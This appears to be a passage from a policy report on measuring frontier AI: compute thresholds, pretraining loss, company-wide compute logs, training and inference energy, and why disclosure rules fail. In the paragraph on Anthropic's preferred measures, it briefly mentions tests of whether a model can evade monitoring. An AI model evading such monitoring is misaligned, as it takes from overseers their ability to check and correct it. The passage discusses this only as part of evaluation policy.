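Delay makes sense only if a government expects to know more when the delay ends. Measurement methods may well improve in two years, but the link between compute and capability is more likely to weaken, because the trends eroding it are continuing. Someone who thinks compute already predicts capability too poorly should want to abandon or replace the metric rather than delay reporting it.

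GovAI presents California's law as a way out of the dilemma because it makes companies disclose evidence about risks that lawmakers can use later. In November, less than a year after the law took effect, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state standards that all AI companies would have to follow and for independent testing throughout training and use. California did not need a perfect indicator to start, though the incidents of 2026 probably influenced the state more than any company's disclosures did.

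#### The case for another metric

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers compare their models by pretraining loss. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. If a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good model with a sixth of the compute, the model's loss is the same but its compute figure is misleadingly low.

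Loss also has problems as a measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing loss but points out that it doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, but had nearly the same loss. Loss also varies with the test data and with how each company splits text into tokens, so a regulator could not easily compare two developers' figures.

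Loss and capability can improve at different rates, even within one company. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluation group METR and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. According to Radar Digital, measured capability did not accelerate as much, and researchers disagree about why. OpenAI tested the models on a small set of its own code, so part of the pattern could be an artefact of the test.

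Kaplan lists several drawbacks to using loss as a limit, including that it would give companies an incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of a finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new systems. These measures are closer to the risks that governments care about, but most of them come too late to give warning before a training run. They would work better alongside an early compute estimate than in place of it.

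#### The case for more reporting

If capability now depends on compute used outside the main training run, governments could ask developers about that compute too. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log all the chip-hours it uses and publish how it divides them. Research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute in one of their illustrations, and 20% in another where the company has deliberately slowed down and uses 51% to serve customers.

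A company-wide log would include experiments, synthetic data, the training of teacher models and reasoning at inference time, which one model's training total can omit. It would show how much computing a company devotes to advancing AI, though not how capable any particular model is. It would also be more intrusive and easier to manipulate. An engineer could label a job as safety research when it mainly improves the model. Dean and Larsen concede that a basic version would not withstand companies determined to cheat. They estimate that stronger audits could reduce the error to about 6%.

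Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how developers allocate compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic gives a snapshot of its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators verify them. This weakens the argument that such reporting must wait for more research, at least for large developers. It does not show that a small company could do the same at a reasonable cost.

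Of the three options, requiring more reporting fits the evidence best, because training compute has become less informative mainly because of what it leaves out. Developers should probably have to report only a few extra figures. A regulator could learn a good deal from total training compute, the amount used for reinforcement learning, the source of any teacher model and the results of a few standard tests.

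### What training energy leaves out

The objection to reporting training energy is instead that training electricity may be the wrong thing to look at. A figure in MWh does not become a less accurate measure of electricity when algorithms improve.

For a popular model, inference soon uses more electricity than training did. With the request figures used earlier (0.24 watt-hours each, 2.5 billion a day), the 5,000 MWh used to train the hypothetical model would be only about 2% of its total electricity use after a year. If the same model answered only a million requests a day, a year of inference would take about 88 MWh, and training would account for 98% of the total. A regulator therefore can't tell what share of a model's electricity use the training figure covers without knowing how many requests the model answers.

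A customer who compares models only by training energy could even choose the one that uses more electricity overall. A developer may train a model for longer so that it can be smaller and use less energy per request. Suppose this raises training energy from 5,000 to 8,000 MWh but cuts each request from 0.24 to 0.20 watt-hours. At 2.5 billion requests a day, the smaller model saves 100 MWh daily, which offsets the extra training energy in 30 days.

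The source of the power can affect emissions more than the amount used. A run six times as large as the hypothetical one would still emit less on BLOOM's French grid (about 1,700 tonnes) than the hypothetical run would on GPT-3's American grid (about 2,100 tonnes). This comparison requires the MWh figures for both runs, so the sensible response is to report location as well as energy use.

The importance of inference and the differences between grids are good reasons to treat training energy as one part of a larger account, but they don't justify waiting, because delay won't make inference less important or grids identical. They are also a reason for a government with limited time to ask for inference energy before it spends years perfecting the training figure.

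### Whether anyone acts on the figures

A government could collect all these numbers without changing anything. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy: Three Disclosure Fallacies* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways disclosure rules fail, drawing on studies of food labels, loans and privacy policies. The paper concerns training data rather than compute or energy, but the problems are general enough to be a useful test of reporting rules for those too.

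A specification gap occurs when the information that companies disclose is not what the stated aim requires. For example, a person who wants to know whether a developer trained on their personal data learns little from a general summary of the dataset. Energy reporting under the AI Act has a similar gap.

| Aim | Figures needed | What EU developers now record |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a model's total electricity use | Training energy and inference energy | Training energy |
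| Estimate its emissions | Energy, location and time | Energy |
| Help customers choose an efficient model | Published energy use for the same task | Compute for a sample task, which customers cannot see |
| Follow the growth of training energy | Comparable totals over several years | Totals that each developer calculates its own way |

The enforcement gap is the difference between what the rules require and what officials check. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both federal agencies responsible for food labels later stopped checking them by random sampling. Energy reports should be easier to check than reports on training data. An official can compare a figure in MWh with chip-hours and meter readings, whereas nobody can reliably work out from a finished model what is in its training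 data. Developers also have less to fear from reporting energy use honestly, since a figure such as 5,000 MWh usually can't lead to a lawsuit in the way that admitting to the use of copyrighted books can.

The impact gap is the most serious for energy. Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure changes a company's behaviour only if people understand the information, have a real alternative and put enough pressure on the company to improve. Even then, companies may respond in unhelpful ways. After the United States required sesame on allergy labels, more products listed it as an ingredient because over-reporting it was less risky for companies.

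The EU's training-energy figures do not meet even the first of these conditions, because customers never see them. The AI Office sees them, but the Act does not limit training energy or require developers to reduce it. Lawmakers dropped the Parliament's proposal to do that. An official who learns that one model used five times as much electricity as another can check and record the figure. The figures may also help the Commission with the label and the common method it is studying.

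Critics are right to question how useful reporting would be. Shen and colleagues warn that enforcing disclosure can draw staff away from policing more harmful conduct, and that disclosure is "not the right tool" for every policy goal. They recommend choosing a clear aim, using a standard format and getting the information to people who can interpret it, such as journalists, academics and non-profits. The spread of the claim that a ChatGPT query uses 3 watt-hours suggests that journalists, at least, would use an official number if they had one.

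Waiting would not settle who uses the figures, because a government has to decide who may see them and what they can do with them. Public purchasing is one practical place to start, since the German comparison of language models mentioned earlier had to rely on energy estimates. A ministry choosing between such models would need to know how much energy each one uses for a typical task, which the AI Act does not yet require any developer to report.
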